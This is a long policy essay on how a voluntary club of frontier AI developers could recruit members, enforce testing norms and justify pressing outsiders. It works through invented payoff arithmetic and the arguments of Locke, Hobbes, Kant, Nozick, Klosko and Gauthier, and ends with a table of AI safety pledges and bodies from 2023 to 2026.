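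The threat to abandon the agreement is believable only if the remaining developers would lose little by doing so. Three developers that test together just break even, so they might well stop if a fourth left. This threat could keep a club of four together, with each member getting 1 and each outsider getting 4. No outsider would want to join, since a fifth member would get only 2. If the industry had a hundred developers instead of ten, the club would still have four members.

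In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) reached the similarly discouraging result that agreements without an outside enforcer could do little to improve matters when many countries shared a natural resource. This held both in a model where the number of signatories, the terms and the outsiders' responses all depend on one another, and in one where countries deal with each other indefinitely and can always renegotiate. The frontier AI industry is more promising because it has few developers, but more developers will matter if others keep catching up.

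*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) also found that cooperation lasts more easily in small groups. The paper simulated 100 AI researchers, divided into groups of up to 20, who could either give up some of what they had to follow an ethical norm or ignore it. If too few members of a group followed the norm, everyone in the group risked losing part of what they had. Researchers tended to copy others who had done better. Small groups were most likely to keep cooperating when following the norm took little sacrifice and members thought failure was dangerous.

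The simulation supports starting with a few developers and a norm that isn't too burdensome. But each simulated group's success depends only on its own members' efforts, whereas three real developers can't protect themselves from an accident at a fourth. A body that starts small to encourage cooperation therefore still needs a way to add members. The simulation also assumes that everyone who promises to cooperate does so.

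### Penalties for members and the coverage threshold

A club that wants its members to test properly has to check on them, and those checks sometimes produce wrong results. A developer deciding whether to join will count the risk of an unfair penalty as a reason not to.

Let c be the share of the industry's capability that belongs to developers inside the club whose testing someone can verify. Suppose the members-only benefit is V₀ when coverage is close to zero and rises steadily to V₀ + V₁ when the club covers everyone. Membership has a net cost of C, and an honest member has a probability q of suffering a mistaken penalty that costs it F. Joining is worthwhile only if

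V₀ + V₁c ≥ C + qF,

so coverage has to reach at least

c* = (C + qF − V₀) / V₁.

In the invented industry, all ten developers are equally capable, C is 2, V₀ is 0 and V₁ is 4. If the club never makes mistakes, c* is 50%, or five developers, as before. If mistakes give an honest member a 5% chance of losing 12, the threshold rises to 65%, or seven developers. A benefit that doesn't depend on the club's size lowers the threshold. If V₀ is 1 and the club never makes mistakes, c* is 25%, and three developers are enough.

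Penalties must be large enough to deter members from collecting the club's benefits while secretly skipping the tests. A developer that cheats saves 3 but loses the 1 that its own testing was worth to it, for a net gain of 2. If the club catches half of all cheats and wrongly penalises 5% of honest members, the penalty must exceed about 4.4 to make cheating unprofitable. A club of six can set the penalty as high as 8 before honest members would rather leave. A club of five can't impose any penalty without driving them out, since its members only just break even without one.

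Better detection helps more than harsher punishment. If the club caught 80% of cheats, a penalty of about 2.7 would be enough, and honest members would have less to fear from being penalized by mistake.

This calculation leaves out a lot. The benefit of membership probably doesn't rise in a straight line, as the example of reputation showed. Developers differ in how much they fear rare, large losses, and they decide repeatedly while watching one another. Coverage can also fall without anyone leaving, if a member's testing becomes impossible to verify or an outsider overtakes the members. The threshold is most useful as a warning that a club can be too small to enforce its own rules.

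### Making it costly to stay outside

A club can also make outsiders worse off. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" of countries that would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on imports from nonmembers. He argues in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* (Issues in Science and Technology) that efforts like the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, are unlikely to succeed unless they adopt some features of a club. In his simulations, the only coalitions that were stable without penalties barely cut emissions, but small tariffs could hold together a large group with ambitious cuts.

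In the arithmetic for the ten developers, charging each outsider 2 affects the decision to join in the same way as giving each member 2. But a penalty can hurt a developer that had good reasons not to join, such as a badly written norm, while a reward leaves outsiders no worse off than before.

Critics of climate clubs mainly question whether member countries would carry out their threat to impose tariffs on outsiders. Tariffs raise prices for the members' own consumers, outsiders may retaliate, and international trade rules limit discrimination between trading partners. Companies cannot impose tariffs. The closest a group of AI developers could come is refusing to deal with outsiders, which could break competition law.

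Governments have more ways to reward members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists getting countries to participate among the main challenges for an international body that sets AI safety standards. It tentatively suggests that countries might accept safety rules in return for access to advanced AI and a share of its benefits. That offer would appeal most to countries that can't build such systems, but the participation of countries with their own frontier developers matters more.

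### Threat information

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already warn one another about threats, a benefit reserved for members. For example, a member might learn that someone has found a way to plant harmful material in training data, and check its own data before the attacker reaches it.

This benefit should grow with the number of members, like the 0.4n in the example, because each one sees attacks the others have missed. But it also depends on what members choose to reveal. A company that reports a flaw in its own model gives its rivals information that is embarrassing and perhaps commercially useful. It would rather receive warnings than send them, and it can free ride inside the club by staying silent. The body could require each member to contribute, though nobody can easily prove that a rival has found a flaw and kept quiet.

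Six large companies belong to the Forum, but they may have joined because membership required little of them. Their membership therefore doesn't show that they would follow an expensive safety norm to keep receiving warnings. A better test would be whether they stayed if the Forum shared warnings only with members that, say, tested for three months before every release.

The Frontier Model Forum may not want to use its warnings in this way, because it describes its mandate as sharing information between industry, civil society and government.

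### Liability protection

Legal protection is easier to withhold from outsiders than knowledge is. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be optional, but a developer that met the body's standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) when a customer misused its model.

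The protection would be limited. Victims couldn't sue the developer of a certified model for misuse, such as a thief using it to steal from a bank's customers, but they could still sue if the model escaped during a test and started defrauding people on its own.

Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He argues that no company could pay for all the harm people do with such a general technology, and that regulation should deal with the worst of it. He also thinks lawsuits are an unpredictable way to set safety standards, since judges and juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms.

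This offer is attractive for a voluntary body because the first certified developer gets the same protection as the tenth. In the earlier formula, this protection raises V₀, which lowers the number of developers needed to start a club.

Under this protection, however, someone harmed by a misused model loses the chance of compensation from its developer, and the developer loses one reason to prevent misuse. Certification reduces risk only if it makes developers more careful than the fear of lawsuits would. Ball would let several private bodies compete, which could produce better methods of checking but could also tempt them to attract developers with easy standards. He includes safeguards against lowering standards this way.

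Developers with few assets or customers in the United States might also not want the protection, because they have little to fear from American courts. Those that publish their models' weights may want it but be unable to qualify. As Ball acknowledges, they often can't monitor how people use their models, so if the standard of care required monitoring, H, I and J might not qualify.

In a study of environmental programmes run by government agencies, Coglianese and Nash found that those with the most significant regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members. They attribute this to how agencies design the programmes. An agency that gives up some of its power over a firm is likely to ask for more in return, so a larger reward may not attract more members. Liability protection might therefore attract a few careful developers but not the ones whose conduct most needs to change.

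### Whether to withhold safety knowledge

The case for keeping safety knowledge from outsiders is that sharing it would give them less reason to join. If members spend money finding and fixing flaws, and outsiders receive every fix for free, members are paying to help their competitors. Some might leave, and there would then be fewer fixes to share.

The argument against withholding fixes from outsiders is that an outsider's accident can harm everyone. In the equal-risk version of the industry, with only A, B and C bound, sharing their fixes with outsiders lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 13.7% to 10.6%. Withholding the fixes would have to bring in two more members to do as much good, since the chance with five bound and no sharing is 10.5%.

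Sharing could still backfire. If A, B and C gave up the norm because membership no longer offered them anything, and all ten developers ended up with a risk of 1.5% each, the chance of an accident would be 14.0%, slightly higher than if the fixes had stayed secret. The argument therefore depends on how many developers would join to get the knowledge and how many members would leave if they had to share it. Nobody has measured either number for the AI industry, but a governance body could learn something by asking developers what they would do.

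A detailed description of a jailbreak can help an attacker as well as a defender, so members may have to keep it from a developer with poor security even if they don't care whether that developer joins. They could often send the developer a software patch, or a warning to switch off a feature, without explaining how the attack works.

A governance body can most safely withhold benefits whose absence hurts only the outsider. A developer without a safety certificate or legal protection may lose business, but this doesn't directly make its models more dangerous. Because a developer that doesn't know about a serious flaw puts other people at risk, the body can share urgent fixes with everyone and reserve its certificate, legal protection and perhaps earlier access to research for members. If those benefits aren't enough to make developers join and stay, withholding fixes as an added incentive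 is risky.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

Developers can also attach conditions to their promises so that they aren't the only ones being careful. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

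The example of the ten developers shows why a company might want such a condition. If A tests and nobody else does, A gives up 3 and gets back 1. An unconditional promise commits A to that loss, and a company that expects to break such a promise under pressure may prefer a conditional one it can keep. But a conditional promise protects the public less, and it is weakest when the race is close and developers are most tempted to cut corners.

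A developer's promise to pause can depend on its rivals' position or on their conduct, and the choice affects whether anyone pauses. Suppose three developers are about equally advanced, and each would be glad to pause if the other two did. None of them pauses if each has promised to do so only when it has a clear lead. But if they can check on one another, and each has promised to pause whenever the other two do, all three can stop together. A minimum participation clause turns this second kind of promise into a joint agreement.

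Promises about conduct are harder to verify. Anyone can use public benchmarks to see roughly which company's released models are ahead, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has stopped training a new one. Promises of restraint that depend on keeping a lead also give fast followers some control over whether the leaders hold back. If D is four months behind and keeps going, it can end A's pause by catching up. A body whose members make these conditional promises may therefore need to recruit D even if D's models pose little danger.

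## Justifying the norm to those who never agreed

Some developers will turn down every offer. Suppose J, one of the three open-weight developers in the invented industry, has thirty staff and a single product. It plans to publish the weights of a model that might help strangers break into hospital networks. A, B and C have founded a body whose members test every model before release. J refused their invitation to join, has promised nothing, and thinks its own brief checks are enough.

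The members may be able to put pressure on J, but they also need to know whether doing so would be right. A full case against J has to show that releasing the untested model would be wrong, that somebody may force J to stop, and that a private body of J's competitors may be the one to do it. Political philosophers have worked on a similar problem for centuries, because every state claims authority over people who never agreed to it. Most were writing about states, so some of their reasoning may not apply to a club of three companies.

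### Consent

In *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), Locke argues that because people are by nature free, equal and independent, nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. He adds that any number of people may still form a community, because those who do not join keep the liberty they had before.

On this view, J has no duty to follow the body's rules. Locke lets people combine because doing so leaves everyone else as free as before, and this reason also limits what they may do together. If A, B and C test their own models, J is as free as it was. If they persuade the only affordable supplier of computing power to turn J away, J is less free, and they can no longer use Locke's reason to defend their association.

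J's liberty has limits too. Locke did not think natural freedom included a right to harm others, and he thought anyone could punish a person who harmed them. J can avoid the club's rules by refusing to join, but still has a duty not to harm people.

Few citizens sign an agreement with their government, so Locke also relied on tacit consent, which people give through their conduct. Justice Harvard's *Consenting Adults*, a guide to a university lecture, summarises Locke's view that people tacitly consent to a majority's tax laws when they choose to live in a society. The members might similarly argue that J has accepted their rules by selling models in a market that their testing has made safer.

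People sometimes consent without words, as when someone orders a meal in a restaurant and so agrees to pay for it. But the diner knows what ordering means and could easily have left, and the restaurant is entitled to set terms on its own premises, whereas A, B and C don't own the market for AI models. J's sales may show that it accepts the law of the countries where it sells, but not that it accepts extra rules written by some of the other sellers.

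J also couldn't refuse without giving up its business. David Hume objected to tacit consent in a similar way in 1748, comparing a poor man who stays in his country to someone carried onto a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

Some conduct short of joining counts as consent. If a developer outside the body advertises that its models meet the body's testing standard, it has made a promise to its customers. If it uploads a model to a host whose terms require test results, when it could have chosen another host, it has agreed to test. But it can avoid both commitments by making no such claims and hosting its own models.

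### Hobbes and the dissenter

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that where no common power rules, there is no law, and without law nothing people do is unjust. The result is a war of everyone against everyone. To escape it, people agree with one another to give up their right to govern themselves to a sovereign, either one person or an assembly.

*Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of the book, deals with someone who voted against the sovereign the majority chose. If he joined the assembly voluntarily, he tacitly agreed to accept its decision. Whether or not he joined, he must now submit or remain in the condition of war, where anyone may destroy him without injustice.

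Suppose D attends the safety body's founding meeting, argues against the testing norm, loses the vote and walks out. Hobbes would hold D to the result. For a voluntary body, attendance seems too weak a sign of consent, since a company might attend only to learn what its rivals are planning. If the invitation had said that everyone present would accept the majority's decision, D's attendance would be much closer to a promise. Organisers who want that commitment should ask for it openly, though fewer companies might come.

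J never attended, so only the choice between submission and war applies to it. By Hobbes's reasoning, if no common power stood over J and the members, J would do nothing unjust by releasing its model. The members couldn't accuse it of breaking a duty, but they could treat it as a danger, and J would have no claim to their restraint.

Inside a country with a working government, the argument supports the members even less. A citizen who submits to Hobbes's sovereign gets protection from everyone else, but if J joined A, B and C, it would still be exposed to accidents at the six developers outside. J also already has a sovereign, which protects J and the members from each other. If the members broke into J's servers to delete the weights, they would be doing what Hobbes wanted a sovereign to prevent.

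Hobbes's argument might suit rival governments better, since no common power governs them. Even then, it would explain why a government might act against a dangerous outsider, but it would not show that the outsider had done anything wrong.

### Kant and the duty to accept a common judge

Kant also thought people must leave the state of nature, but he held that anyone who refuses does wrong, even if they behave well. In section 42 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he argues that people who can't avoid living side by side must enter a common legal order. *The Moral Foundation of Right* (Guyer 2024) explains his premises. People have bodies, set their own ends and live on a finite surface, so they can't avoid interacting. Each may be only as free as is compatible with equal freedom for everyone else.

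A common legal order needs someone to make the rules, someone to apply them to particular disputes and someone to enforce the result. Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, explains why Kant thought all three branches were necessary. He quotes lectures in which Kant urges people to stop seeking their rights by their own judgment and leave that judgment to a legislator and a judge.

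Suppose J thinks its model has a 1% chance of helping someone attack a hospital and considers this acceptable, but the hospital disagrees. J might be right, but as long as J's opinion settles the matter, the hospital's safety depends on J's choice. On Kant's view, J wrongs the hospital by insisting on judging its own case. This argument applies even if J never agreed to anything and never benefited from anyone's restraint.

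The same reasoning applies to A, B and C, which are also private parties judging a case in which they have an interest. If they impose their own risk threshold on J, its freedom depends on their choice. Kant's *Theory and Practice* distinguishes contracts that unite people for an end they happen to share from the union under public laws that everyone ought to join. A voluntary safety body is the first kind, so J may decline to join it. But J may not refuse all public law on dangerous releases.

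*The Postulate of Public Right*, a study of Kant's *Doctrine of Right*, emphasises that he thought rightful relations were possible only in a legal order with a defined constitutional form. A standards committee run by some of the companies it judges would not be such an order.

J could object that it is already subject to a state. If the legislature has considered mandatory testing and rejected it, J can say that the public authority has decided and the club is trying to overrule it. J's defence is weaker if the legislature has never considered the question, but even then Kant's argument would give the members a reason to ask for a law, not a reason to act as though they had already made one.

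The argument is harder to apply when J and the people it endangers live under different governments. Kant thought individuals had a duty to enter a common state, but he did not think this meant states could be forced into one, and he proposed a voluntary league of states instead. A hospital abroad might therefore have a good complaint against J but no common judge to take it to.

### Fair play

In 1955, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested another way to acquire a duty without consenting to it, an idea John Rawls developed. According to this principle, which Nozick (1974) sets out and then argues against in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, people who restrict their own liberty under the rules of a just venture that benefits everyone have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited.

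J looks like a clear case. If the other nine developers test, it benefits from their work and pays nothing.

Nozick replies with a story about a neighbourhood that finds a public address system. The neighbours assign each adult one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, and after 138 days your turn comes. You would rather have no broadcasts than give up a day. He thinks you owe your neighbours nothing, because people can't create a debt by handing out benefits nobody asked for, any more than someone can throw a book into your house and demand payment.

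One repair is to require a contribution only from those whose benefits would exceed the cost of contributing. Whether J meets this condition depends on how many others test. In the earlier arithmetic, three developers that test together only break even, so a club of two, with J as the third member, couldn't accuse J of unfairness on this basis. A club of three would have only a weak case, because with J as the fourth member, J would be only slightly better off than with no scheme.

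Nozick thinks this condition is still too weak. The person who benefits least might have to do as much as everyone else. Someone might also refuse to cooperate in order to get a scheme they prefer considered. J might believe that AI would be safest if anyone could inspect a model's weights. Submitting to private tests would then strengthen an arrangement that J hopes to replace.

The philosopher George Klosko replied that examples like the public address system involve benefits people can easily do without. Protection from attack is different, because nobody can live an acceptable life without it. Klosko argued that we can presume everyone wants such a good, even if they never sought it. He added that the good must be worth what each person must contribute and that the scheme must share its benefits and burdens fairly.

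Preventing attacks that shut down hospitals easily counts as a good nobody can do without. Klosko's other conditions are harder to meet. If the tests cost $2 million whatever the developer's size, A can easily afford them while J may go bankrupt. The scheme also has to work, and in the version of the industry where open-weight developers are riskiest, testing by A, B and C barely lowers the chance of an accident, so J owes them little in return.

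Even if J does owe restraint, it owes this to the developers that have restrained themselves. A hospital harmed by J's model isn't one of them, but it can still complain that J put it in danger, and this complaint would be just as strong if no developer tested. Fair play explains why J's competitors might resent being undercut, but not the main reason for having a safety norm.

A person can also owe something without others being entitled to force him to provide it. Nozick imagines a cautious person who promises to do something for you only after you have promised never to force him to do it. He then owes you the act, but you may not compel it. So if Klosko is right about J's duty, the members may criticise J for free riding, but they need a further argument to justify coercing it.

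### Nozick's independents

Nozick accepts much of Locke's starting point and rejects the principle of fair play, so he can't rely on gratitude or a general duty to join. He still thinks an association may sometimes restrain people who never joined it. His argument starts in a state of nature, where people hire protective agencies to defend their rights and punish wrongdoers. One agency becomes dominant in each territory. A few "independents" refuse to hire it and punish wrongdoers by their own methods, which may lead them to punish innocent people.

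The independents are more like J than Hobbes's dissenter is. The agency is a private association they never joined, and their conduct might never hurt anyone.

An agency, or a safety body, could respond to a risky act in three ways:

1. Forbid the act and punish anyone who does it, even if nobody gets hurt.
2. Allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone who is harmed.
3. Allow it if the person responsible compensates everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not.

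Compensating only the people who are harmed is much simpler to administer than paying everyone at risk. But the person responsible may escape detection or be unable to pay, and some injuries may be beyond compensation. People may also live in fear, and those who are never attacked would receive nothing for it. Nozick describes a man who hears that someone collected $2,000 for a broken arm and thinks that person was lucky. If a stranger told the same man that he might break his arm next month and would pay him $2,000 if he did, the man would spend the month afraid.

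The same reasons count against simply billing J for the damage. A company with $20 million can't pay for a $1 billion disaster, and nobody can compensate a patient who dies because an intensive care unit lost its computers. Investigators might never discover which model the attacker used.

### What an association may forbid

Nozick argues that an association has only the rights its members hand over to it. Three companies acting together may therefore do to J only what one of them, or a single hospital, could rightfully do alone. Their market share and technical skill give them no extra authority.

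This restriction causes a problem when a danger is the sum of many small risks. Suppose everyone agrees that a 12% yearly chance of a serious accident is tolerable. With A, B and C testing and the other seven developers, D to J, each at 2%, the total chance is 13.7%. It would fall to 11.9% if any one of the seven stopped releasing models. J is no more dangerous than D, so there is no obvious reason to stop J instead of D.

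In Nozick's view, no person or group in a state of nature is entitled to decide which of the seven may continue. The seven could hold a lottery for permits, perhaps tradable ones, but each would do better by staying out and letting the others cut back. Taxing the risk or allowing only the most valuable activities would require a central authority.

The members have a better case if J is far more careless than everyone else. Nozick argues that people have to tolerate procedures for deciding guilt that are close to their own, since every procedure is a little worse than somebody's favourite, but may forbid much riskier ones, such as consulting tea leaves. By the same reasoning, if the members' safety tests miss 10% of dangerous flaws and J's miss 12%, the members should leave J alone, but if J's miss 80%, they may have grounds to stop the release.

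People may also resist a procedure if they can't find out whether it is reliable. By analogy, J should give others enough information to judge its tests. Nozick distinguishes this demand from a demand for prior approval. If people could punish anyone who judged them by a procedure they hadn't approved, a criminal could reject every court. The members could therefore ask J for evidence that its tests work, but they couldn't punish it merely for lacking their certificate.

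He admits that the difference may disappear in practice. A dominant association acts on its own view of which procedures are reliable, and nobody else has the power to do the same. It will publish a list of approved procedures, and few people would dare to use one that wasn't on it. If a body such as SAFA became powerful enough, its list of approved tests could become compulsory for outsiders in the same way, even though nobody had given it the right to impose them.

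One of Nozick's principles supports testing even where no association exists. Suppose a person knows that an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition held. Under this principle, he may not act until he has put himself in the best feasible position to find out whether the condition holds, and has found that it does. J knows that publishing its model could endanger hospitals unless the model lacks certain abilities. J is well placed to check before publishing and can't recall the weights afterwards, so it should test.

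### Harm that depends on someone else's choice

J could object that its model won't attack a hospital unless a criminal decides to use it that way. Nozick discusses a related problem he calls "preventive restraint", which means restricting people to reduce the risk that they will violate others' rights. He distinguishes a dangerous process already under way from a danger that depends on a person's future decision to do wrong. He thinks it is illegitimate to restrain someone merely because he may later decide to do wrong.

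An AI agent that might escape during a test fits the description of a process already under way. A model that a criminal might misuse is a harder case, because someone other than J has to make a wrongful decision before any harm occurs. Nozick counts gun control as preventive restraint, but not laws against publishing the plans of bank alarm systems. Dangerous model weights resemble those plans in some ways, although they also have many legitimate uses. The argument for restraining J is therefore stronger for accidents than for misuse.

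The distinction also keeps self-defence from justifying too much. If A could forbid anything that might one day make it less safe, it could forbid J to grow into a serious rival, and J could forbid A, B and C to combine against it. Nozick raises this objection to his own theory, noting that a right strong enough to let the dominant agency restrain others might also let them prevent it from forming.

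### The duty to compensate

Nozick thinks that people who forbid a merely risky act sometimes owe compensation to the person they restrain. His main example is a driver with epilepsy, who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Nobody can know this in advance, so others may forbid him to drive. But in a society that depends on cars, the ban seriously disadvantages him, and the people it makes safer should compensate him for that disadvantage.

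He doesn't want this principle to cover every dangerous activity. You owe nothing to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, and a factory's neighbours don't have to pay its owner for lost profits when they forbid an efficient but very dangerous manufacturing process.

Nozick first tries to distinguish a ban on driving from a ban on a dangerous factory process by asking whether almost everyone does the banned activity. Most people drive, and very few use the process. But the factory owner could describe the activity as "earning a living", which most people also do, so Nozick instead asks whether the ban leaves someone disadvantaged compared with the normal situation. A manufacturer that loses its only way to earn a living might be disadvantaged, but one that loses its best option and still has other profitable ones is not.

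Nozick argues that you may have a right to forbid something only on condition that you compensate the people you forbid from doing it. This is his answer to critics who might say that you either have the right and owe nothing, or don't have it and should stop. He concedes that he hasn't worked out the details and isn't completely comfortable relying on the principle.

The payment covers only the disadvantage, after subtracting what the person would have spent anyway. If taxis would cost the driver $6,000 a year and running a car would have cost him $4,500, the others owe him $1,500.

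### A small developer barred from a release

Suppose A, B and C are entitled to stop J from publishing its model until the model passes tests that cost $2 million. J had planned to spend $500,000 on its own checks and can't afford more. It has no other product, so it will close if it can't publish this one.

J's position is similar to the driver's. The members could pay it $1.5 million towards the tests, or run the tests themselves and charge it up to $500,000. If the model passed, J could publish it. D might face the same bill but be able to pay it and carry on, in which case the members would owe it nothing under Nozick's principle. The duty to compensate is meant only for outsiders that the norm would seriously disadvantage.

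If J's model fails, the members don't have to replace the profits J hoped to make. J might be able to repair the model, publish a weaker one or sell access through a service that it can monitor. If J can do none of these, the principle might require the members to help it find another way to stay in business. Nozick says only that someone who loses his only livelihood in this way should "perhaps" be compensated.

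J also can't charge the members as much as they would pay to avoid a disaster. Nozick compares selling one's restraint with blackmail. A writer who finds a secret may charge for leaving it out of a book, but only as much as he would lose in royalties. If J never wanted to publish the model and announced its plan only to be paid for stopping, the members owe it nothing, because it loses nothing by stopping.

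The cost of compensation should discourage bans that do little good. If testing cuts J's yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 0.2%, and an accident would cost $1 billion, the expected saving is $18 million a year, far more than the $1.5 million J needs in compensation. If an accident would cost $50 million, the expected saving is only $900,000, so over a single year the members would save money by allowing the release. Nozick thinks this is the right result, because the people who want the extra safety value it less than the ban costs the person restrained.

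Compensation could also ease the fear that a safety body would become a barrier to entry, since A, B and C would have to pay for the disadvantages they imposed on small rivals. But A might gain more from losing a competitor than it would pay in compensation, so having to pay wouldn't always deter an abusive ban. Members may also reject a worthwhile restriction if they alone have to pay for it, because hospitals and the public get most of the benefit when J tests. A public fund would divide the cost among those who benefit more closely than a club's budget could.

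Nozick also considers a ban on risky acts by people who lack insurance. If such a ban were legitimate, those who couldn't afford insurance might be owed compensation, which they could use to buy it. He was surprised that libertarian principles could lead to something like publicly funded insurance. A, B and C could similarly subsidise J's liability insurance, if an insurer would sell a large enough policy to a company with thirty staff. This might work for ordinary losses, but it would do little to compensate patients who died.

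In the doctoral thesis *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (1978), Rabinowitz argues that Nozick's account of risky acts is "radically mistaken". Rabinowitz thinks its errors show the limits of using a state of nature to work out the principles of a just state. The allocation problem among the seven outsiders gives this criticism some support, since individual rights alone don't determine which of them should stop.

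According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick later said that a society may coerce people only to respect negative rights, which are rights not to have certain things done to you. On this view, a rule against exposing hospitals to serious danger might be enforceable, but one requiring J to share its research or pay for other developers' tests would not.

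### Gauthier and mutual advantage

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to justify moral rules to people who care only about their own interests. He argued that rational people would accept limits on their conduct if everyone gained from them, and would divide the gains so that nobody made an unreasonably large concession. They would keep the agreement with others who were likely to keep it too. The bargaining has to start from a fair position, so nobody may improve their own situation by making someone else's worse.

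J would gain from an agreement that made all ten developers test, but it would gain more if the other nine tested and it didn't. Gauthier answers that cooperative people will cooperate only with others like themselves, so J can't count on the benefits while refusing to contribute.

This answer works for benefits the members can withhold, such as private warnings about attacks. It works poorly for a lower risk of disaster, which the other nine can't withhold from J without giving up their own tests. The members might argue that J unfairly improves its position by leaving hospitals to bear the risk. J could reply that it doesn't profit from endangering anyone and that the risk is a side effect. It is debatable whether Gauthier's rule against taking advantage covers this case.

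Gauthier accepted that people who can't contribute to mutual advantage fall outside a morality based on it, and this exclusion is the basis of a well-known objection to his theory. Patients in a country that buys no AI products have little to offer the ten developers, and people not yet born have nothing to offer them.

Suppose the developers can adopt only one of two norms. One prevents failures that annoy their paying customers, and the other prevents attacks on hospitals in poor countries. If they consider only mutual advantage, they will probably protect their customers. The hospitals could gain some bargaining power by reporting incidents or persuading a government to intervene, but their safety would then depend on how much trouble they could cause. A body that wants to protect people in this position needs a moral reason beyond mutual advantage, and may also need to give them a say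 in its decisions.

### What the members may demand of J

The members' best case is for demanding that J test its model competently before publishing it and let others judge the results. Nozick's principle about checking first supports this demand even though J never consented. Klosko's version of fair play also supports it, provided the scheme works and J's share of the burden is fair. These arguments justify holding an outsider to the norm's purpose, though they don't require it to follow every detail of the members' procedure.

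If J refuses, self-defence justifies only limited responses by the members. They may warn hospitals, strengthen their own systems and block attacks. They may also decline to work with J if competition law allows it. In a country with functioning courts, they may not seize J's servers or impose a fine.

The members need a public authority to make their own test compulsory or to decide which of several equally dangerous developers must stop. Kant's argument gives J a duty to accept a common judge, but A, B and C can't appoint themselves as that judge. Hobbes's demand for submission also assumes a sovereign that can protect everyone. A legislature could adopt the members' standard, as long as J could appeal to someone other than its competitors.

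J owes membership dues, shared research and attendance at meetings only if it has agreed to them. The body should therefore publish its testing requirement separately from its membership agreement. If the body offers the two only as a package, J can refuse the package because of the dues, and the members will find it harder to show that J was wrong to refuse the tests.

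## Writing the admission rule

A voluntary body that publishes its testing requirement for everyone still has to decide who may join. A, B and C could accept anyone who promises to test, only developers with powerful models, or only companies they already trust. Their choice affects how far they can blame J for staying outside, because J has a good defence if the rule would have excluded it anyway.

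AI bodies and pledges tried most of the possible rules between 2023 and 2026.

| Body or pledge | Date | Who may join | Who is in | Who is out | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Companies with frontier models, a safety record and money to contribute | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI, Nvidia, every Chinese developer | Take part in its work and fund it for three years |
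| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | AI companies that sign | 16 companies at first, 20 by early 2025 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Publish a safety framework and keep to it |
| Chinese industry commitments | December 2024 | Chinese AI companies that sign | 17 companies at first, including Alibaba and DeepSeek | American developers | Set up safety teams, test models, disclose more |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | July 2026 | Organisations that the Linux Foundation approves | More than 120, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Mistral | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI | Share security tools; a scheme for reporting incidents is a proposal |
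| White House Accord | September 2026 | Companies that sign | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Microsoft, AMD, Palantir | Set up internal controls and audits |
| Paris call | November 2026 | States and companies that endorse it | Six states and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Google, Meta, the US and Chinese governments | Allow some testing, warn early, shut down failing systems |
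| Dumfries House Principles | December 2026 | Companies that the King invited | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others took part | Unclear | None that anyone enforces |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Undecided | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | Meta and most open-weight developers, at first | Likely to cover testing, incident reports and audits |

No company appears on every list. OpenAI and Anthropic come closest, missing only from the Alliance and the Chinese commitments.

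### Capability, safety record and money

The Frontier Model Forum has the most detailed rule. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it with a joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*. The Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria. An applicant must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also have a record of safety work, and commit to joining in the Forum's workshops and activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

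To meet the safety criterion, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must have a review process that could delay or suspend a release, even if it has never delayed one. It must also support safety research, including tests by outsiders.

This criterion helps protect the members' warnings, which a careless newcomer could leak. But it favours developers that are already careful over those whose conduct most needs to change. If H has no safety process and wants to join to get help setting one up, it must first set one up alone.

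Fees may be a larger obstacle than they look. They fund the Frontier Model Forum, whose operating revenue rose from $2 million in its 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report*. If six members had paid that $3 million in equal shares, each would have paid $500,000, or $1.5 million over three years at the same rate. Amazon could easily pay that, but a single year's share would use up J's whole budget for safety checks. A body that wants small developers to join can charge dues in proportion to revenue.

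Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. The Forum said they had to show that they were building towards frontier models or deploying them, and had a record of building safety measures into development. Its list of announcements up to February 2026 shows no later admission. Its home page named only the four founders in August 2026, but that is weak evidence that Amazon and Meta had left, since the Forum's director had named all six members to Congress in June.

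### A developer four months behind

In 2023 the founders defined frontier models, according to ITBusiness.ca, as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this would cover only a model better than every other model available, and a company could stop counting as a frontier developer as soon as a rival released a stronger one.

The Frontier Model Forum's later definition, which it uses for membership, is wider. It covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. The Forum chose a broad definition to include more companies that could contribute to its work.

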